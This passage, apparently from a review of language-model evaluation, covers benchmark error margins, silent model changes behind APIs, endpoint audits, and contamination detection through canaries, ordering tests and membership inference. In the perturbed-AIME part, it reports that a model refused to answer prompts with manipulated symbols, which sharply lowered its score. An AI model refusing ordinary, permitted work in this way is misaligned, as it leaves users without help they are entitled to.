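$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Two models with standard errors of 0.7 points have a combined error of about 1.0 if the tester ignores the pairing, and 0.7 if $r$ is 0.5.

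Miller illustrates this with two invented models called Galleon and Dreadnought.

| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought scores higher than Galleon on two of the three tests, and by wider margins than Galleon's lead on the third, MATH. But only the difference on MATH is hard to explain by chance.

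Many benchmarks are too short to distinguish models with similar scores. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five. With 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, and one answer per question, the smallest difference detectable at that rate is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it is 7.5 points.

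None of these formulas accounts for the choice of settings. A score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a margin of error of about 3.5 points if the tasks are independent, but using a different scaffold can change the score by several times that amount.

### The model behind the name can change

A tester who keeps every setting the same may still get a different model next month. The company may have trained it further, changed its system prompt or stored its weights as less precise numbers to make it cheaper to run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a provider might switch to a smaller model at busy times or send different kinds of requests to different models, though it doesn't report finding either practice. System prompts do change. Three times in 2025, users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system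 prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

The best-known dispute about a changing model concerns *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers at first asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, meaning divisible only by themselves and 1. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

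But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "yes". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Neither version usually carried out the divisions needed to find the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost capability. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, and that the cheaper training companies regularly do afterwards can bring out or suppress those capabilities.

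Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers to their own test. GPT-4's score on the mixed set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A score of 84% is far better than guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's findings. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no prime factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the non-prime numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could reject 16,450, for example, just by checking whether it was even.

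Another of their tasks supports the distinction between behaviour and capability more clearly. The model had to count the "happy numbers" in a short range, which takes simple but repetitive arithmetic, and the prompt asked it to work step by step. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average length of its replies fell from about 2,160 characters to 10. When the prompt did not ask for steps, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. So the June version was no worse at answering without steps, but it had largely stopped writing them out when asked.

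The grading method contributed to another apparent decline. Chen and colleagues initially counted a programming answer as a success if the whole reply ran as code. The June version had begun adding other text around its code, so its replies failed. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this method did not test whether the code was correct.

They also accepted that the distinction does little to help a customer whose product has stopped working. If a company builds software around a prompt and the prompt stops getting good answers, the company has to find a new one, even if the model can still do the task. OpenAI had at least labelled the March and June versions separately, and customers do not always get that much notice.

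### Checking what a provider serves

Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. Outsiders can run the original model themselves and compare its answers with those from a company's endpoint (one model offered at one provider's address). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test that requires only black-box access to the endpoint.

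In the basic version, the tester takes 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and collects an average of ten continuations per prompt from the original model and ten from the endpoint. The test measures the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}.$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two continuations from the original, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average between two from the endpoint, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average between one from each. If both sources are running the same model, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ should be close to zero. To see how large a $D$ chance would produce, the tester can pool all the continuations, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate $D$. An observed $D$ larger than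 nearly all of these values is evidence that the models differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered, comparing tokens instead of characters. With a 5% false alarm rate, it detected compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It could also detect further training, even when that training was unrelated to the test prompts. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps.

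In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies served four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both Meta's full-precision weights and a commonly accepted 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 were flagged, including all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

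The result shows that the outputs differed, but not why. A provider may have compressed the model, used different software or made a mistake in the settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that different serving software can produce false results even with reputable providers, and that the test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, often at a rate no higher than that of false alarms. So an endpoint that passes may still be running an altered model. Different outputs are also not always worse. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of $D$ and the difference in accuracy.

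Outsiders can't run a reference copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the service with its own earlier answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a cheap way to do this with grey-box access. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Checking an endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three of these affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when asked, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

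Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter, a large intermediary, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore presents a black-box version, which looks for prompts after which two possible next tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so one of the two answers disappears. To find such prompts, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that got different answers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier black-box methods and worked on most of the endpoints they tried.

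### Faults that the company's own tests missed

In August and early September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, a bug in the software that prepares the model's code for the chips, sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand.

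Users noticed the decline before it showed up in Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic explained that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark can miss a fault of this kind. Suppose a model normally scores 80%, and a fault affects 16% of requests and spoils a fifth of the correct answers among them. The score falls to about 77.4%, which is within the 3.5-point margin of error for a test of 500 questions. If the fault affects only 0.8% of requests, the score falls by about a tenth of a point. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service.

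Faults and complaints have continued. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a potential problem with one of its models on the API.

The limit on reply length that Anthropic tried in April 2026 was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse that spring. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. In early March Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users complained, and it reversed the change in April. In late March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. None of these changes affected the API, so an outsider who tested the same models through the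 API in those weeks could not have detected the problems Claude Code's users were having.

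## Finding out from outside whether a test was in the training data

Even a tester who has fixed the settings and knows which model is answering may not know whether the questions were in its training data. Outsiders can look for evidence in several ways, and can sometimes prove that a model trained on a benchmark, but can't rule it out.

### Copies, paraphrases and stray answers

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of test questions in the training data. Web crawlers collect test files from public sites. Zhang and colleagues point out that testers also send questions to a company's API, and the company may store them and train later models on them. Even developers who publish their data can miss exact copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test questions of ZebraLogic,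 a set of logic puzzles, in a post-training dataset for the open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error.

Paraphrases are harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, however different the wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training text, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of their Codeforces problems. Developers' filters mostly detect long runs of identical characters or words, and no single published filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The definition is broad, though. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and ordinary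 code on the web is full of such functions, which a human programmer would also have learned from.

Training data can also contain a test's answers without its questions, as with the Wikipedia articles on which SQuAD's questions are based. One leaked question may also reveal the answer to another. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found that all the commonly used benchmarks contain near-duplicate questions or questions whose text contains the answer to another. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of improper shortcuts by AI agents, notes that people build new datasets from benchmarks, and these can include test material without matching it word for word.

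### Practising the type of task

Some models get better at a test without seeing any of it. A developer may add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. They show that it distorts comparisons between models, though they do not consider it malpractice.

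They tested 56 models with public weights, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted each benchmark's accuracy $A$ to

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $C$ is the pre-training computation, $c_e$ is the point on the log scale at which models begin to beat guessing, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this training, $\theta$ was about half a point on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant.

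Memorised test questions probably do not explain the original gap. Newer models had no advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, under the usual method, which checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. When the researchers instead listed the options for the same questions and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

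### What the score alone can't reveal

Say a model has met a share $c$ of a test's questions in training. Let $p$ be its score on the questions it has not met and $q$ its score on those it has. The observed score is

$$s = (1-c)\,p + c\,q.$$

If $c$ is 0.2, $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.95, then $s$ is $0.48 + 0.19$, or 0.67. Exposure adds $c(q-p)$, or 7 percentage points.

The tester sees only the overall score of 67%. A model that has seen none of the questions and gets 67% of them right would have this score, and so would one that has seen half of them and gets 95% of those right but only 39% of the others. If $s$ is the score, $c$ is the share of questions the model has seen, and $q$ is its accuracy on those, then its accuracy on new questions is $p = (s - cq)/(1-c)$. The tester can't calculate $p$ without $c$ and $q$, but knowing $c$ alone would limit its possible values. If $c$ were 0.2,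 and the tester assumed only that exposure does not lower scores, $p$ would have to be between 58.75% and 67%.

A developer who knows which questions leaked can drop them and score the rest, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. This works only if the leak did not also help with the remaining questions. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 or 11 points. In such a case $p$ itself is inflated. Part of the gain may have come from the worked solutions that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote for the training examples, since solutions from a better teacher raised scores further. Training on similar texts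 that were not duplicates barely changed the scores.

### Asking the model to recite the test

Researchers who have a model's training text can search it for the test questions, while others have to look for evidence in the model's behavior. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, collected in a public database 566 reports that use one approach or the other, but they warn that the reports are hard to compare because their methods differ so much.

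Some benchmark makers mark their files with a canary string, a unique run of characters, so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. If a model can produce the string, its training data probably included some of the files. A tester can check this with only black-box access. Zhang and colleagues describe how this check can fail. People copy questions without the string, and a developer can delete the string but keep the questions. A web page that quotes the string without any test material can cause a false alarm.

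Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu proposed a more direct check in 2023, which also needs only black-box access. The tester gives the model the benchmark's name, the part of the benchmark an item comes from, and the beginning of the item. If the model completes the item exactly or almost exactly, the tester counts it as seen. OpenAI later probed models for SWE-bench answers in a similar way.

Reciting a test item is fairly convincing evidence that a model trained on it when the text is long and distinctive. Recitation is weak evidence if the next few words are easy to guess, and the method has no known false-alarm rate. The method also misses many items, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it, or the developer may have trained it not to recite. A tester could also miss memorised text by sampling at a high temperature. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative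 Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on many copies of MATH, a set of competition problems with written solutions. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40.

### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test whose false-alarm rate the tester can set. It uses the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file. If the benchmark's makers shuffled the questions first, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model that did train on the file may do so, because it may have learned which question follows which.

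The tester joins the questions into one text in the published order and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives its words. The next step is to shuffle the questions and do the same again, $m$ times. If $k$ of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{m+1}.$$

If the model gives the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffles, $k$ is 0 and the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. A model that was not trained on the file would produce this result one time in a hundred. The p-value cannot be lower with 99 shuffles, however well the model has memorized the file.

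Oren and colleagues therefore also use a version that splits the file into blocks (50 in their main experiments) and shuffles only within each block. For each block, the tester subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. This can give very small p-values without billions of shuffles.

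To test the method's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The block version detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, they detected about half of the test sets that appeared two to four times.

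This is a grey-box method, despite the "black box" in the paper's title, because it needs the probability of each word in texts the tester supplies. Many services don't provide any word probabilities.

The test can also give false alarms if the published order was not random. MMLU consists of 57 files, and the test flagged 14 of them for at least one of two models that could not have trained on MMLU: GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark, and BioMedLM, which trained only on medical literature. Models may assign a higher probability to some orders even without having seen the questions, such as an order that puts near-identical questions side by side. Benchmark makers could prevent these false alarms by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so.

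Oren and colleagues applied the test to four public models and eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With about 30 tests, there is about a 3% chance of getting at least one value that low by chance alone, so they treated the result as borderline.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to tell whether one particular text was in the training data. It relies on models' tendency to find training text more probable than other text. The basic score for a text of $L$ tokens is its average log probability,

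$$LL(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

and the tester counts the text as a member of the training data if the score is above some threshold. Plain, repetitive text gets a high score whether or not the model trained on it. Some versions correct for this by how far ordinary compression software can shrink the text, and others use only the text's least probable words. All of these need grey-box access.

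Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tried five methods on the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and found most results close to guessing. Large models train on enormous amounts of text and see most of it only about once, so any single text leaves little trace. Texts outside the training data also often share long passages with texts inside it, which makes it unclear what should count as being in the training data, as with paraphrased test questions.

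Stronger methods do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models to learn how probable a text is when a model has been trained on it and when it hasn't. Their attack's AUC still stayed below 70% in practical settings. An outsider could hardly train suitable reference models for a closed model whose size, training method and data are all unknown.

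Some studies reported much better results, which led to a dispute about how to test these methods. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) attributes most apparent successes to flawed set-ups that let a method succeed without detecting membership. For example, the popular benchmark WikiMIA takes its members from older Wikipedia articles and its non-members from articles about events after the models' training, so a method can separate the two from mentions of recent events. According to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), the rival benchmark MIMIR avoids this by splitting a single collection at random. MIMIR then discards non-members that overlap heavily with the training text, which may make the task easier again because the remaining non-members are unusually unlike the training data.

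Puerto and colleagues found that membership inference works when the tester pools evidence from many documents. Pooling suits benchmarks because they contain hundreds or thousands of questions.

Other methods work on services that return only text. SaMIA (2025) has the model continue the opening of a text several times and measures how much the continuations overlap with the real ending. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) gives the model the first words of a text, asks for the next word ten or a hundred times, and estimates from the replies how probable the true next word is, with partial credit for words with similar meanings. It does this for every word in the text, then repeats the process with known training texts placed in front, and again with texts the model has never seen. The membership score is calculated from how the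 three results differ.

On an updated version of WikiMIA, the AUC was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91% for GPT-5-Chat. If the two groups of articles again differ in date, these scores may partly reflect that difference rather than membership in the training data. On MIMIR, the AUC averaged 73% for the largest Pythia model, but was only 57% on general web pages.

The method is slow and needs verified examples of training and unseen texts, which outsiders often lack. Testing 240 short texts took about 240,000 requests per model and cost between $78 and $267. In an experiment on an open model, the AUC was 85% when all 14 example texts placed in front of the tested text were labeled correctly, and 49% when six were mislabeled. Testers without verified examples can use artificial substitutes, which gave an AUC of 75%. Passages written by another model replaced the unseen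 texts, and the tested model's own continuations of unfinished passages replaced the training texts.

Even a method with a respectable AUC can be a poor guide to whether a particular question leaked. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Niu and colleagues detected 22% of the training-data members for Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose the same rates held for a test of 1,000 questions, 200 of them leaked. The method would flag 44 leaked questions and 40 clean ones, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong. The total of 84 flags would still be evidence of a leak, since a clean test should produce only about 50. But to rely on that comparison, the tester needs to confirm the 5% false-alarm rate on similar questions that the model has certainly not seen.

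### How much exposure raises a score

Researchers who train their own models can add test questions to the training data and measure the effect. Bordt and colleagues did this with questions from seven benchmarks, keeping 10,000 others out of training for comparison. The table gives the accuracy of three models on questions that appeared different numbers of times in their training data.

| Parameters | Not seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
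|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

For the largest model, 12 copies in the training data raised accuracy by 30 points. If only a tenth of a test had leaked that often, the total score would rise by 3 points, according to the mixture formula.

These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that popularized it. Many recent models are trained on far more, which can erase the effect. Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued with clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, the model did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times in its training data than on new ones. They also added four copies of each question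 from four benchmarks to the training data of OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard step that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step $t_1$ that directly remains at step $t_2$ is

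$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda).$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a training update's contribution to the weights remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot even faster. Bordt and colleagues estimate from such calculations that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

Forgetting is not always complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a follow-up, also found much forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data. Models forgot less when the later text repeated itself, and remembered best when the copies came at regular intervals throughout training, which is roughly how copies scattered across a web crawl would arrive. Leaks in post-training data, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles, may also last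 longer because much less new text follows them.

Problems that require a written solution seem to need more copies in the training data before scores rise. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models of up to 344 million parameters with as many as 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores barely moved with ten copies or fewer and jumped to the maximum at around 100. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, so the models had only memorised the text. Spiesberger and colleagues found gains on questions their model had not seen, but it had about 20 times as many parameters and could already solve some of the problems.

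In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, a single copy of the test in the training data made the reference solutions measurably more probable but did not raise the score. Exposure can therefore leave a grey-box trace without inflating results. The researchers could recognise the trace because they had trained matching models on clean data, whereas outsiders have no such counterpart to a commercial model.

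### What a positive or negative result establishes

If a test file's makers shuffled it, a very small p-value from the ordering test is close to proof that the model trained on that file or a copy in the same order. Long, accurate recitation of an item is strong evidence that the item was in the training data. Neither result gives the values of $c$ and $q - p$ in the mixture formula, so a tester can't use either result to correct the score. The model may have trained on the file so early that doing so no longer raised its score by the time of release.

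A negative result is strong evidence only against numbers of copies that the method reliably detects. The ordering test detects about half of cases in which the training data contain two to four copies of a benchmark, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a tester initially thinks that no copies and two to four copies are equally likely, a negative result lowers the probability of contamination only from 50% to about 34%. If the alternative were ten or more copies, a negative result would nearly rule out contamination, provided that Oren and colleagues' detection rates also hold for much larger models.

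The ordering test would also miss paraphrases, training on similar tasks, and a file that the developer had reshuffled before training. Testers can estimate how inflated a score is by comparing it with the score on newly written questions of the same difficulty.

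## Tests the model cannot have seen

Testers can avoid much of the work of checking whether a model has seen a test by using questions that did not exist, or that nobody had published, when the developer trained the model. They can write a new test modelled on an old one, alter the old test's questions, wait for new exams, keep questions private or set problems that nobody has solved. Each method has a weakness, and most of these tests become less reliable with age.

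Questions from the old public tests have leaked into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a public model from the Chinese company Baidu, by giving it a few solved examples and a question, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. It reproduced other questions from the same tests with their answers, including 96% of the problems in HumanEval. When the researchers marked all the leaked items wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This is a strict correction, because the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

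### New copies of an old test

The company Scale AI made GSM1k to resemble GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). People wrote each problem without using a language model, after seeing three GSM8K problems that took a similar number of steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. They kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems, chosen partly so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

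To check that the new problems matched GSM8K, the researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K, so the new test may be slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Chance could easily produce a difference of 3 points between tests of these lengths, but not 8. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

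The best models may have done well because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

A lower score on a new test does not prove contamination, because the new questions may simply be harder. *Excess Separability* (2026) raises this objection to GSM1k, which could differ from GSM8K in some way that its makers did not match. In the notation of the mixture formula, let $p'$ be the model's accuracy on the new test. The drop is then

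$$s - p' = c(q-p) + (p-p').$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having seen some of the old questions, and the second is the difference in difficulty. The first term is zero for a model that has seen neither test, so a tester can use such a model to estimate how much harder the new questions are.

*CoEval* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, and GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%, which ranked the two models correctly. Without the extra training, the same model also scored about 10 points lower on the new questions than on the public ones. The memorising model's score dropped by 26 points, so about 16 of those points came from memorisation, assuming the new questions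 are harder by the same amount for both versions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues ran the same kind of check with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out too early to have trained on GSM8K. Neither model's score differed much between the two tests. But models this old solve few such problems, so the check would probably miss a modest difference in difficulty.

MMLU-CF, a replacement for MMLU, shows how badly a difference in difficulty can confuse a comparison between an old test and a new one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites and filtered them down to 20,000. They reworded the questions, shuffled the options and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new test. But the researchers had deliberately chosen harder questions, and replacing an option can make a question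 harder still, so these two scores don't show how much of the 14.6-point drop came from contamination. The new test's questions also came from the web, so a model may have seen them in their original wording.

The order of the models is more informative, because extra difficulty affects all of them. Llama-3.3-70B was one point ahead of Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU but 2.8 points behind it on MMLU-CF. Llama may have had more exposure to MMLU, or the two models may differ in how well they handle hard questions or unfamiliar answer options.

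### Altered questions

Writing a new test by hand is slow, so researchers often alter an old one. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 problems that require the same steps as the originals but usually have different answers.

Another version adds a clause that sounds relevant but does not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

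| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination could explain the lower scores in the middle column. They also hypothesised that the models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning, and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

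The first part of this evidence has not held up well. A score of 87% on 100 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points, but the significance test that Mirzadeh and colleagues used treated the original score as exact. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and allowed for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models' scores had changed significantly. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining significant cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but do not think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

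Contamination cannot explain why irrelevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's score. The model did as well on problems with new names and numbers as on the originals, but scored about 32 points lower when an irrelevant clause was added. It was easily distracted, which is a different fault from having memorised the answers.

Later models are much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and made the changes gradually stronger. Only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the prompt contained distracting material, and the stronger models mostly handled rewording and reformatting.

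*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made 13 kinds of changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but open-weight models did far worse, and some scored zero on problems in scrambled or visually encoded text. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer prompts with manipulated symbols. A lower score on altered problems can therefore reflect refusals rather than a loss of ability.

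Programming agents still show large drops. Scores on DeepSWE, a coding test that VentureBeat covered in May 2026, varied widely when it was new. GPT-5.5 led with 70%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, though it had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, another coding test. By November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on 89 of DeepSWE's tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that their scores fell to 62.5% and 68.0% on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of those tasks. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, but the drops could also mean that developers had fitted their models to DeepSWE when it was only months old.

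Other researchers have designed tasks in which familiar patterns of text lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), models had to follow the rules of invented languages from a description without examples. The rules combined features rare or absent in real languages. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied a lot between models, and the results do not show how well a model would do on more ordinary work.

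### Questions newer than the model

A tester can also use an exam that took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its main training data end. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do this routinely, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes both as collecting recently released questions. LiveCodeBench takes new problems from the programming sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. LiveBench draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and uses only questions with definite answers so a program can mark them. Zhao and colleagues point out that frequent updates make such tests expensive to run. Models' scores are also comparable only if the models took the same edition.

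*Uncheatable Eval* measures how well models can compress newly published text, rather than asking them questions. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits to store it. The method needs at least grey-box access, and it measures prediction rather than success at a task.

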